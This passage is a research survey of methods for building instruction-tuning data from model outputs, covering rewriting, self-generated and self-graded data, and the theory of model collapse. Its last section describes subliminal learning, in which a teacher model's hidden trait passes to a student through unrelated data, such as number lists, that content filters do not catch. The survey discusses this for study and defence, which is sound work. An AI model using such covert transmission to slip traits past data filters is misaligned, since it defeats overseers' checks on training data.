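*Reflection-Tuning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to rewrite whole datasets in two steps. ChatGPT first reads an instruction and its answer, and criticises the instruction on five points: the topic's complexity, the detail and knowledge an answer needs, any ambiguity, and whether the task involves reasoning. It then writes a new instruction and answers it. In the second step, it criticises that answer for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, and writes a better one. Only the final instruction and answer go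 into the training set. The criticism comes before the rewrite and can shape it, whereas in AlpaGasus ChatGPT explained each score after giving it.

The prompts, which Li and colleagues print in the follow-up paper, *Selective Reflection-Tuning*, require ChatGPT to explain why the instruction and the answer are "not good", even if both are fine. This avoids the opposite problem, which Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) report in *Shepherd*, where Alpaca 7B tended to praise every answer when used as a critic. But it also means that every pair changes. The first prompt asks for a difficult new instruction that makes sense without the old one, so the result is more a related task than a corrected version of the original. Both prompts ask for as much detail as possible, and the average Alpaca answer grew from 65.5 tokens to 377.2.

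A Llama 2 7B model trained on the rewritten Alpaca data had a win rate of 76.99% on AlpacaEval and averaged 56.18 on four benchmarks with fixed answers. Li and colleagues compare these scores with 26.46% and 50.21 for the official Alpaca model, which uses the older LLaMA base. In the IFD experiments, Llama 2 7B trained on the original Alpaca data scored 27.75% and 55.25, so rewriting explains nearly all of the rise on AlpacaEval but less than one point of the rise on the benchmarks. The results were similar at 13B, with 83.42% and 58.93 on the rewritten data, compared with 35.00% and 58.78 for Llama 2 13B on the original.

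### Feedback on the student's own answers

Reflection-Tuning produces the same dataset for every student, whereas *CITING* (Feng, Wang and Sun, 2023) starts from the student's own answers. GPT-4 sorted Alpaca instructions into five types and wrote criteria for each, such as accuracy and concision for factual answers and originality for creative ones. A LLaMA 7B model already trained on most of Alpaca then answered 1,000 instructions, and GPT-3.5 revised each answer using the criteria for its type.

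The student learns to revise its draft. If Q is the instruction, c the criteria, r the student's draft and r′ the teacher's revision, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log P(r'_t \mid Q, c, r, r'_1, \dots, r'_{t-1})$$

At test time, the student writes a draft and then revises it. A program finds the type whose instructions are most similar to the new instruction and supplies that type's criteria.

With GPT-4 as judge, CITING beat the ordinary instruction-tuned model in 79.4% of comparisons on average, and a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback in 73.4%. The experiment didn't include a model trained on 1,000 answers that GPT-3.5 wrote from scratch, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from learning to revise and how much from learning from a better teacher.

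Feng and colleagues also repeated the procedure, each time having the teacher revise the newly trained student's answers. On Alpaca questions, GPT-4 rated the first-round answers clearer than the ordinary model's in 75% of cases and less clear in 21%. The fourth-round answers were rated clearer than the third-round answers in 45% of cases and less clear in 38%. On reading comprehension, two of the three quality measures got worse in the fourth round, which the researchers attribute to the model forgetting its earlier training. Small differences between rounds mean little, because some of the reported percentages add up to 110%.

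In one of their examples, the instruction asks for five names for an environmentally friendly energy drink. The first draft already meets this request with five names, including GreenBurst and EcoFuel. The revision adds a short explanation to each name and replaces two of them. The second revision changes GreenBurst to "GreenBurst Radiance".

Feedback is easier to check on problems with a known answer. In *Democratizing Reasoning Ability*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) developed a method called tailored learning, with ChatGPT as the teacher and GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, as the student. In the first round, ChatGPT writes step-by-step solutions to all the training problems and the student learns from them. In each later round, the student attempts the problems again, and a program collects up to four wrong solutions for each. ChatGPT receives the problem, one wrong solution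 and the correct final answer, and writes four better solutions. The program adds those that reach the correct answer to the training set.

The student's wrong solutions have a second use. An extra term in the loss compares the model's internal representation of a correct solution, h, with that of another correct solution, h⁺, and that of a wrong one, h⁻:

$$L_{\text{contrast}} = \max\{0,\; 1 - \cos(h, h^{+}) + \cos(h, h^{-})\}$$

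The contrast term pushes correct solutions together and wrong ones away from them. On the GSM8K maths problems, the student scored 2.7% before training, 15.6% after one round and 32.0% after several. Adding the contrast term raised the score to 33.1%.

To test whether seeing the mistakes helps, the researchers ran the second round with and without the wrong solutions in the prompt.

| Dataset | Requests to ChatGPT | Correct solutions, mistake shown | Correct solutions, mistake hidden | Student accuracy, shown (%) | Student accuracy, hidden (%) |
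|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5,701 | 5,250 | 4,641 | 28.2 | 26.5 |
| SVAMP (simpler maths problems) | 168 | 166 | 140 | 51.3 | 48.3 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 328 | 317 | 134 | 65.5 | 63.9 |

The student's mistakes helped the teacher most on StrategyQA. One question asks whether a whole haiku fits in a single tweet. The student answered no, and ChatGPT, the teacher, refuted it by writing out a haiku. When ChatGPT wasn't shown the student's answer, it made the same mistake, even though the prompt gave yes as the correct answer.

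The effect on the student was smaller. Its GSM8K score rose by 12.6 points in the second round, and 10.9 of those points came without showing ChatGPT the student's mistakes. Most of the gain therefore came from more training and new solutions to the problems the student had failed. The gains then fell to 2.4 points in the third round and 1.4 in the fourth. On easier datasets they stopped after the second round, partly because the student made too few mistakes to produce much new data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they check only the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning can enter the training set.

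### Rebuilding low-rated examples

In *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, first posted in October 2025, Yang, Li and colleagues rebuild low-graded examples instead of discarding them. They used GPT-4o-mini to grade about 300,000 examples from five datasets, including Alpaca and WizardLM, and corrected the grades with DS2. They then selected the examples graded 0 to 2 and removed those that depend on an exact format, such as code and tables, leaving 123,786.

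The method groups similar examples, picks representatives and combines them into new ones. For each pair of sources, GPT-4o-mini first decides whether they belong to the same field, related fields or unrelated ones, which determines which three of nine merging strategies it will use. It writes one new instruction and answer per strategy, then checks whether each keeps the key terms and has a clear question, enough context and a direct answer. Every kind of failure has a ready-made repair instruction, which a program adds to the prompt for the next attempt. A second cycle checks and repairs only the answer. Each cycle allows three versions, and if none passes, the program keeps the one with the fewest faults. The method produced 54,888 examples.

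The scores below are averages over five benchmarks with fixed answers.

| Training data | Examples | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low-rated examples | 123,786 | 45.7 | 51.8 |
| Random low-rated examples | 54,888 | 48.3 | 54.7 |
| Low-rated examples rewritten one by one | 54,888 | 46.1 | 52.7 |
| Merged examples without checks and repairs | 54,888 | 45.6 | 51.9 |
| Merged examples with checks and repairs | 54,888 | 52.2 | 57.4 |
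| All high-rated examples | 131,247 | 50.3 | 56.0 |
| Full pool | 300,932 | 48.7 | 56.8 |

Rewriting the bad examples one by one gave worse results than training on a random selection of them unchanged. Reflection-Tuning had more success with rewriting, but its large gains were on open-ended answers, which this study did not test. Selecting by IFD did worse still, scoring 42.2 for Mistral and 49.8 for Llama, the lowest score of any selection method for each student. A pool of low-rated examples probably contains many mismatched answers, which can score high on IFD.

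The lead over high-rated data is fragile. With TruthfulQA excluded, Mistral scored 52.9 when trained on the rebuilt examples and 53.1 when trained on the high-rated ones, while Llama scored 59.9 with the rebuilt examples and 60.8 with the full pool. Yang and colleagues also checked 30 of the new examples by hand against their sources. The question was clear in 28, but only 18 had a faithful and consistent answer, and only 14 met all five criteria. GPT-4o-mini both wrote and judged the examples, so it could easily have missed its own errors. The researchers add that merging may have changed the mix of tasks, so better quality may not fully explain the gains.

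### Keeping a rewrite only when the student's scores improve

Selective Reflection-Tuning (Li et al.) keeps the two rewriting steps but uses the student's scores to accept or reject each rewrite. After the first step, the student computes the perplexity form of IFD for the old and new pairs, and the pair with the higher score goes to the second step, with the aim of keeping the more difficult instruction.

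For the second step, they introduced reversed IFD (r-IFD), which measures how much the answer helps the student predict the instruction:

$$\text{r-IFD}(Q, A) = \frac{\text{PPL}(Q \mid A')}{\text{PPL}(Q)} = \exp\left(L(Q \mid A') - L(Q)\right)$$

Here A′ is the answer inside a prompt that asks the model to guess the instruction. A low score means the answer makes the instruction easy to guess, and the method accepts a rewritten answer only if it lowers the score. The idea comes from instruction backtranslation, in which a model writes instructions for existing texts. Apart from the added prompt, r-IFD equals exp(−RMI), so it contains the same information as the RMI score in QAQ.

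In one example from the paper, the instruction is to reverse a linked list, and the answer is a short program that does so. The r-IFD is 0.148 because the code makes the task obvious. Another instruction asks what type of sentence "I drove to the store yesterday" is, and the answer is "Declarative sentence." This answer is correct and complete, but its r-IFD is 0.921 because nobody could guess the quoted sentence from those two words. A longer answer that repeated the sentence would score much better without being more correct, so r-IFD tends to reward restating the question.

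The first rule has a similar bias. Each rewritten instruction comes with a new, detailed answer, and long answers tend to have a high IFD however hard the task is. The rule also lacks the usual cutoff at 1, so a new pair that the original IFD method would discard can replace a sound old one.

Finally, the researchers drop every pair whose rewritten answer failed the r-IFD test, so that the remaining answers have a consistent style. This left 37,114 of Alpaca's 52,002 examples and 46,325 of WizardLM's 70,000. The second rule is therefore a filter, because when a rewritten answer fails, the student doesn't train on the earlier answer either. Another student would need its own scoring run over both versions of the data.

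On AlpacaEval, selection raised Alpaca's score from 76.99% to 79.58% and WizardLM's from 78.88% to 83.48%. Three people compared the new WizardLM model with the original on 108 prompts, and the new model had 57 wins, 23 ties and 28 losses. Its winning score of 1.27 is more than three standard errors above 1, the score for a draw. The original WizardLM used the older LLaMA base, which may account for part of the difference.

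### Which steps matter

Li and colleagues tested which steps matter by comparing the full method with simpler versions on WizardLM data, using GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives the full method's winning scores, so a score near 1 means the simpler version did almost as well. The scores for 1,030 prompts are recalculated from the published wins and losses, because the published scores differ from the recalculated ones by up to 0.03.

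| Version compared with the full method | 218 prompts | 1,030 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original WizardLM | 1.560 | 1.555 |
| Rewritten instructions only | 1.546 | 1.526 |
| Rewritten answers only | 1.087 | 1.076 |
| Both rewritten, everything accepted | 1.069 | 1.060 |
| Both rewritten, accepted at random | 1.174 | 1.183 |
| Accepted by similarity of instruction and answer | 1.128 | 1.130 |
| Accepted by perplexity | 1.041 | 1.021 |
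| Accepted by IFD only | 1.023 | – |
| Accepted by r-IFD only | 1.119 | – |

Rewriting only the answers worked almost as well as the full method, while rewriting only the instructions barely improved on the original data. The WizardLM instructions may have needed little improvement, and rewriting shortened them from an average of 123 tokens to 67. The result could differ on Alpaca's simpler instructions.

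Random acceptance did worse than accepting everything. This makes sense if the improvement comes mainly from the new answers, because random acceptance rejects many of them regardless of quality. A selection rule therefore has to beat accepting everything, which is harder than beating random acceptance. The full method beats accepting everything by a small margin: 0.060 on the 1,030 prompts, or about two and a half standard errors.

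The evidence for using these particular scores is weaker. IFD alone was within half a standard error of the full method, so r-IFD may add nothing. r-IFD alone did no better than accepting everything. Plain perplexity, which needs neither ratio, was also within one standard error of the full method on the larger set of prompts.

### How far a small rewritten set goes

Li and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B on smaller parts of the final WizardLM data, choosing the examples by IFD or at random. The benchmark average covers ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA.

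| Share of data | Examples | AlpacaEval, IFD | AlpacaEval, random | Benchmarks, IFD | Benchmarks, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 463 | 67.79 | – | 57.31 | – |
| 2% | 926 | 74.29 | 72.13 | 57.80 | 56.13 |
| 5% | 2,316 | 77.78 | 76.40 | 57.91 | 57.07 |
| 10% | 4,632 | 78.43 | 77.11 | 57.71 | 57.06 |
| 30% | 13,897 | 82.48 | 79.73 | 56.89 | 56.80 |
| 100% | 46,325 | 83.21 | – | 56.79 | – |

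With 926 examples, the model reached 74.29% on AlpacaEval. Adding the other 45,000 raised the score by about nine points, and nearly all of that gain came within the first 30% of the data. The full set always did best on AlpacaEval here, whereas with the original Alpaca data a selected 5% did best. The researchers infer from this that few bad examples remain to be removed, which is plausible.

Choosing examples by IFD beat choosing them at random at every size, by 1.3 to 2.8 points on AlpacaEval. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so no single comparison is conclusive, but all four favor IFD. The advantage is small compared with the effect of rewriting. Training on just 926 random examples of rewritten data gave a win rate of 72.13%. Training on all the original WizardLM data gave 61.99% in the IFD experiments, though with an older base model, LLaMA 7B.

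The benchmark average fell slightly as the data grew, from 57.80 with 926 examples to 56.79 with all of them, but that could be noise. MMLU was 47.00 with 926 examples, 42.68 with 1,390 and 46.69 with 2,316, and a four-point swing on one benchmark moves the average by one point.

The rewritten data also contains only single exchanges, a gap that neither score reflects. On MT-Bench, the model trained on the WizardLM version scored 6.54 out of 10 for first answers and 4.59 for follow-ups, and the one trained on the Alpaca version scored 6.65 and 2.89.

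### Whether answers should fit the student

These methods assume that a good answer for one student may be a poor one for another. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*. They had 20 teachers answer the same 100,000 instructions, then trained five small students, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, on each teacher's answers. They scored the students on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests.

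Larger teachers often did worse than smaller ones from the same family. Gemma-2-9b-it was a better teacher than the 27B version for almost every student, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was better than the 405B version. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also beat the 32B version, but the 72B version was one of the two best teachers overall. In a separate test with mixed instructions, a single 4B student averaged 5.72 when trained on GPT-4's answers and 14.90 when trained on Gemma-2-9b-it's. The researchers suspect that the judge marked the GPT-4-trained student down because GPT-4's answers were shorter. If so, the result is weak evidence of how well GPT-4 teaches.

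Xu and colleagues explain the pattern by compatibility, much as a university textbook may be too hard for a primary school pupil. Their measure, the compatibility-adjusted reward, divides the average score that a reward model gives a teacher's answers, r, by a penalty based on the student's average loss on them, L:

$$\text{CAR} = \frac{r}{1 + \beta L}$$

The paper sets β to 3. A teacher whose answers have a reward of 12 and a loss of 0.8 then scores 12/3.4, or 3.5. Another teacher with a reward of 10 and a loss of 0.5 scores 10/2.5, or 4.0, and ranks higher.

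The measure predicted the actual ranking of teachers well, with an average rank correlation of 0.889. But the best reward model reached 0.871 without any penalty. The student's average IFD reached 0.837, and its perplexity alone reached only 0.432. The 0.018 improvement over the reward model is weak evidence that compatibility matters, especially since β is adjustable. Answer quality, as scored by a reward model, already predicts most of a teacher's usefulness.

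Stronger evidence for fit comes from choosing among answers to the same question. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, proposed a method called GRAPE, which collects several answers to each instruction and keeps the one the student finds most probable:

$$A^{*} = \arg\max_{A_j} P(A_j \mid Q)$$

As written, this formula favours short answers because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Averaging per token would remove that bias.

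GRAPE is compatible with IFD, even though IFD favours answers that are hard to predict. IFD selects which instruction-answer pairs to train on, while GRAPE keeps every instruction and selects its answer. A researcher could therefore pick difficult tasks and still give each one the answer to which the student assigns the highest probability.

In the first experiment, six models answered about 80,000 reasoning and coding questions, and a program removed answers with wrong results. Zhang and colleagues trained four students and averaged nine test scores for each. All four did better when trained on the answers GRAPE chose than on those of the strongest teacher, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. Llama-3.1-8B scored 41.5 with GRAPE and 38.8 with the strongest teacher, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 56.7 and 42.9. When trained on three times as many randomly chosen answers, they scored 31.7 and 39.4. The experiment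 didn't include a random selection the same size as GRAPE's, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing answers by their probability and how much from mixing several teachers.

The second experiment did include that baseline. It used existing datasets with 350,400 instructions and 1.03 million answers. The averages below cover six scores, two of them from AlpacaEval 2. The paper labels the first column of results "Highest", but its description of the baselines suggests that the column shows results for the least probable answers.

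| Student | Least probable answer | Random answer | All 1.03 million answers | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 | 32.8 | 34.2 | 35.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5 | 28.1 | 29.9 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.6 | 46.1 | 44.8 | 48.6 |

All three students did best when trained on the most probable answers, worse on random ones, and worst on the least probable. GRAPE also beat training on all the answers, with a third of the data. It helped with a single teacher too. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote ten answers to each instruction and GRAPE chose among them, a Mistral student scored 28.1 on length-adjusted AlpacaEval, compared with 25.8 after ordinary training on that teacher's answers.

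Rewriting may also succeed partly because the new answers fit the student better. Given the instruction as context, Llama 2 7B had an average perplexity of 49.2 on the original Alpaca answers and 2.9 on the rewritten ones. For WizardLM, it fell from 7.5 to 2.5. Longer answers tend to have lower perplexity, which accounts for some of the drop, particularly in Alpaca. But even before any selection, the teacher's rewrites were evidently much closer than the original answers to what the student would have predicted.

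A student's own answers fit it closely, but they can be worse training data than the original dataset. Zhang and colleagues tuned a base model, had it write new solutions and trained a fresh copy of the base model on those. Llama-3.1-8B scored 29.4 with these solutions and 36.8 with the original dataset, and Mistral-7B scored 28.4 and 32.7. They attribute the lower scores to a loss of variety. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, however, Gemma-2-2B learned best from Gemma-2-2b-it, its own instruction-tuned version. A likely reason is that Google had tuned that version on other data, so its answers could pass on skills the base model lacked. The tuned Llama and Mistral models could pass on only what they had learned from the dataset their solutions replaced.

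## Models that write and grade their own training data

A model that writes its own training data has no stronger model to learn from, so any gain has to come from human-written text or from separating the model's better answers from its worse ones.

### Instructions for existing web texts

In *Self-Instruct*, GPT-3 wrote both the instruction and the answer in each pair, and many of its answers were wrong. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) took the answers from web pages instead, so the model only had to write an instruction to match each one. The team, which was at Meta and is separate from the group behind IFD, named the resulting model Humpback.

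The method starts with 3,200 human-written pairs of instructions and answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. The researchers used these pairs to train one copy of LLaMA to write an instruction for a given answer. This model then wrote instructions for 502,133 web passages. A second copy, trained on the same pairs to answer instructions, rated each new pair out of 5. The researchers trained a new model on the human-written pairs plus the best-rated web pairs, had it rate all the web pairs again, and trained the final model on the second selection. In that selection, 195,043 pairs scored at least 4 and 41,821 scored at least 4.5.

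Some instructions fit their passages better than others. For a passage about the Asscher, baguette and emerald cuts, the model wrote a request to list the most popular diamond cuts of the Art Deco era. For a company's description of its sports coaching, the model wrote a question from the company's owner about what to include in materials for parents. That passage reads like the materials themselves, not advice on writing them.

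Later methods try to fix such mismatches. In *HSS-Synth* (2026), a model answers the generated instruction, and a program drops the pair if its answer is inconsistent with the original text. *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction* (2025) has a model draft an answer and then revise it using the web text. *CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (2025) does without the human-written starting pairs and reports better results than backtranslation that uses them.

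### Growing the data with and without grading

To test the grading step, Li and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on increasing amounts of ungraded pairs, pairs that scored at least 4, and pairs that scored at least 4.5. They measured each model's win rate against text-davinci-003. The win rate kept rising with more graded data but did not improve with more ungraded data. Neither the 7B model nor a 65B one had levelled off at 40,000 examples. Adding graded examples therefore helped well beyond the roughly 1,000 good examples that LIMA had suggested are enough.

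The researchers also compared whole datasets by fitting a curve to the win rate w at different numbers of examples N:

$$w = \alpha \log N + C$$

The slope α was 6.95 for Humpback's data, 5.69 for WizardLM, 4.43 for Open Assistant, 2.86 for LIMA and 1.99 for Alpaca. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the data adds about 4.8 points with Humpback's data and 1.4 with Alpaca. Every dataset got the same number of training steps at each size, so longer training doesn't explain the differences. But LIMA has only about 1,000 examples, so its slope is based on very few sizes. Humpback's data also includes the Open Assistant pairs. The selected web pairs alone did no better than the Open Assistant pairs, and the large gains came from combining the two.

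The graders were not very accurate. One of the researchers labelled 250 pairs by hand and judged a fifth of them to be high quality. The first grader found 9% of the good pairs, and 44% of the pairs it chose were good. The second found 44% of the good pairs, and 52% of its choices were good. GPT-4 found 92%, and 88% of its choices were good. Models trained on 100 examples chosen by the first grader, the second grader and GPT-4 had win rates of 35.7%, 37.7% and 41.0%. More accurate graders led to higher win rates, as expected, but the standard errors were about 3 points, so this order could be due to chance.

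On AlpacaEval, the 65B Humpback scored 83.71%, compared with 62.70% for a LIMA model of the same size. But the improved answers weren't always correct. In one example that the paper presents as improved mathematical reasoning, the task is to find Jeff's average speed when he jogs a 3-mile course twice, in 20 and 25 minutes. The model trained only on the human-written pairs counted one lap and answered 4 miles per hour. The model also trained on the web pairs counted both laps, but calculated 6 miles in 45 minutes as 13.33 miles per hour instead of 8.

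### Practising a single task

In *SELF-GUIDE*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could train itself for one task with only an instruction and up to three examples. Vicuna-7B first generates new inputs for the task at a high sampling temperature, which makes them more varied. It then answers each input at a lower temperature, with the original examples in the prompt. For classification tasks, the model writes each input to fit a randomly chosen label, which keeps the labels balanced, and then labels the input again.

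A program discards pairs that contain greetings or stray symbols, and pairs whose length is more than two standard deviations from the average of the original examples. Vicuna then trains on the remaining pairs. The researchers tuned the method's settings on 11 other tasks with known answers, so it does rely on some outside data.

After Vicuna was trained on synthetic data it had generated itself, its average accuracy on seven classification tasks rose from 33.2% to 47.7%. On four writing tasks, its score for overlap with reference answers rose from 41.6 to 59.4. Much of the classification gain came from learning the format. Before training, 45% of Vicuna's outputs contained no valid label, and afterwards all of them contained one. Training on the same data with random labels still raised accuracy to 42.0%, so the model's own labels account for only 5.7 of the 14.5 points gained.

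On two of the tasks, the trained model seems to have given the same label every time. Its accuracy was about 33%, and the distance between the distribution of its answers and that of the true labels was 1.33. A model that always gave one answer would get the same results on a task with three equally common labels (the distance would be 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3). One of these tasks counts as a gain of 32.6 points because untrained Vicuna had scored 0.5%, and the other counts as a loss of 18 points. Accuracy on film reviews also fell, from 90.0% to 82.2%.

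Training on the three original examples alone gave 45.0% on classification and 52.9 on writing, and the synthetic pairs raised these scores by 2.7 and 6.5 points. On the writing tasks, an average of 27 synthetic pairs worked as well as the full set.

### Model collapse and the value of a grader

In Humpback, people wrote every answer. If a model writes the answers too, and each new model trains on the previous model's output, mistakes can accumulate. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the decline in performance when successive models train on more and more generated data.

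Rare material is especially easy to lose. If one in 10,000 of a model's outputs uses an unusual but valid method, a sample of 5,000 outputs has a 61% chance of containing no example of it. A new model trained only on such a sample would have no example of the method to learn from. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) finds that collapse no longer occurs if researchers add each round of synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing the real data.

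Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied a different remedy, which is to select among the generated answers. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and a grader accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so about 82% of the kept set is right. In general, if p is the share of wrong answers, φ the chance that the grader keeps a right answer and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one, then

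$$\text{share right after grading} = \frac{(1-p)\,\phi}{(1-p)\,\phi + p\,\psi}$$

The theory covers a task with two possible labels and a simple classifier as the student. With two labels, all the errors on a given kind of example point the same way, so the data works like a vote. If right labels outnumber wrong ones in the kept set, the errors cancel out as the data grows, and the student becomes perfectly accurate. If wrong labels are in the majority, it learns the exact opposite of the truth. The two sides balance when (1 − p)φ = pψ, which gives the highest error rate that selection can overcome:

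$$p_{*} = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

With no grader, φ and ψ are both 1 and p\* is 0.5, while a perfect grader has ψ = 0 and p\* = 1. In the example above, p\* is 0.75, above the error rate of 0.40. That error rate is also below 0.5, so the theory predicts that with unlimited data the student would succeed even without the grader. The grader becomes essential when most answers are wrong. With the same grader, the student would still succeed if only 30% of answers were right, because 56% of the kept set would be right, but it would fail at 20%, where that share drops to 43%.

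Only the ratio of φ to ψ affects the accuracy of the kept set. A grader that accepted 9% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones would also produce a set that is 82% right, though a tenth of the size. Humpback's results imply that its first grader was close to this, accepting 9% of the good pairs and about 3% of the others. The ratio was about 4 for the second grader and 29 for GPT-4. A grader that misses most good examples can therefore still be useful when the pool is large.

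Like DS2, the theory assumes that the grader's mistakes on different examples are independent, which may not hold in practice.

### Producing a good answer and recognising it

Feng and colleagues tested the theory on a small transformer that predicts the eigenvalues of a matrix, a task where a program can check every answer. The model's first choice was within 1% of the truth in 20.2% of cases. When it generated 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was that close in 60.4% of cases. But the candidate with the lowest perplexity was that close in only 19.2% of cases, so the model could often produce a good answer without being able to identify it by perplexity.

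New models trained on up to 10 million unchecked predictions did worse than the original, which had trained on 200,000 correct examples. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. The researchers then tried checkers that passed every right answer and some wrong ones. The new models overtook the original at a p\* of about 0.65, when the checker passed roughly 54% of the wrong answers. Only about a third of the kept answers would then be right. The paper calls 0.65 close to the theoretical threshold, but a model that is wrong 80% of the time should require a p\* of 0.80. A lower p\* may have been enough because wrong eigenvalues differ from one another and don't add up to a consistent false answer, whereas wrong labels in a two-label task do.

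Self-selection did work in a second experiment. The researchers tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of 307,000 news articles with human summaries, then had it summarise all of them. Training on the summaries with the lowest perplexity under Llama-2 itself produced a better model than the original. Selecting summaries with Llama-3, which writes better ones, worked about as well as random selection.

Feng and colleagues attribute the different results to what the model was choosing between. In the eigenvalue test, it chose between answers to the same question, so it had to identify the correct one. In the summary test, it chose between articles, including many it hadn't trained on, and could favour those that were easy to summarise. A model's perplexity can therefore help in choosing which questions to train on even when it can't identify the best answer.

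### Self-grading in recent work

Some newer methods use the model for the whole process. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Self-Alignment Optimization, in which a model generates prompts through role-play, answers them and evaluates its own answers.

*Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) gave Qwen3-4B only the questions. The model wrote eight solutions to each question, then ran three checks on every solution, five times each. In the first check, it tried to reconstruct the question from the solution and compared the result with the real question, much as r-IFD does with probabilities. The second covered facts and logic, and the third covered overall correctness. A solution entered the training set only if it passed every check all five times.

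The model's accuracy rose from 59.3% to 69.3% on AIME 2026 and from 39.3% to 46.0% on HMMT, both maths competitions. (The abstract's gain of 16.7 points is the sum of these two gains.) Checking only whether each solution was correct gave an average gain of 4.9 points, compared with 8.4 for the three checks. Training on the checked solutions also raised accuracy by about 4 points on each of two coding tests, while training on unfiltered solutions left the model worse than before.

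*Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) reports the opposite for unfiltered data. Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose from 42.4% to 55.3% on one of the same coding tests after training on its own raw solutions. Both teams barred the model from picking very unlikely tokens, so that restriction alone can't explain the disagreement. Differences in the exact sampling settings, the questions or the models may explain it.

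Neither result shows what happens over many rounds. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) trained four coding models on 5,000 of their own programs in each of five rounds. Some runs left the programs unfiltered, while others filtered them by a fixed outside rule, such as whether the code compiles, or by the model's own score. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, stricter versions of the Python benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP. For each type of filter, it shows the version that did best on HumanEval+.

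| Model | Before training | No filter | Outside rule | Own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 10.4 / 5.8 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 9.2 / 9.8 | 12.2 / 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 12.2 / 7.1 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 / 38.8 | 13.4 / 21.4 | 17.1 / 9.0 | 13.4 / 17.5 |

Every model got much worse under every filter. Song and colleagues conclude that stable self-training needs outside verification. They prove that a model's own score becomes useless once it accepts all of the model's likely outputs at the same rate (the case where φ equals ψ). In one run, acceptance scores rose while correctness fell. But in the final results, the outside rules did worse than self-scoring on HumanEval+ for three of the four models. A likely reason is that these rules didn't test whether a program solved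 its problem. For Qwen, the compile check raised the share of accepted programs that ran from 33.4% to 89.8%, but a program that runs can still give the wrong answer.

*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) got better results with a stricter outside check. Over three rounds, the share of a model's programs that launched cleanly on unseen kinds of task rose from 8.8% to 42.2%. This measure is close to what the filter tested, although the paper reports that the programs also worked better.

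Even a good outside grader can limit how accurate a model becomes. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model that estimates the coefficients of a linear equation, with a grader that accepts data points close to its own estimate. Early rounds can improve the model by reducing random error, but over many rounds its estimate converges on the grader's. If the true slope is 2.0 and the grader's estimate is 2.1, a model that starts at 2.6 will improve, while one that starts at 2.02 will eventually get worse. A stricter grader changes how fast the model's estimate converges, but not the value it converges to.

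A model that grades itself has no independent source to check its answers against. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) reports that a model improved using problems it wrote itself, but acknowledges that the method can only amplify what the model already knows and that its consistent errors still enter the training data. Having a program supply the answers may avoid this. In *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026), a 7B Qwen model improved about as much from simulators it had written as from those written by GPT-5.

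### Traits that pass through a filter

A filter can only remove flaws that it detects. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from data with no visible sign of it, which they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the design. Researchers give the teacher a trait, for example with a hidden instruction to love cats, and then have it respond to unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers. They train a student on these responses and ask it questions related to the trait. In the original experiments, a filter removed any explicit reference to the animal before training.

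The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, as they usually do in self-training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested transfer between two different models, OLMo and Qwen, with 5,000 answers for each trait. After Qwen was trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for dogs, the share of its answers naming dogs fell from 10.1% to 5.2%. In the other direction, OLMo's share rose from 11.9% to 13.2%. The rates for cats and tigers did not clearly increase in either direction.

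The paper's explanation is that a hidden instruction has much the same effect as adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the teacher's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector from the data. The same vector may not have that effect in a model with different internals, which would explain the failed transfer between OLMo and Qwen. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises other work that traces the effect to a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Leaving those tokens out of training removes most of the transfer.

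But using a different model as the teacher does not reliably prevent transfer. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between base models that did not share starting weights, training data, size or architecture. Other researchers found transfer between model families when the teacher answered a broad range of ordinary requests instead of generating number lists.

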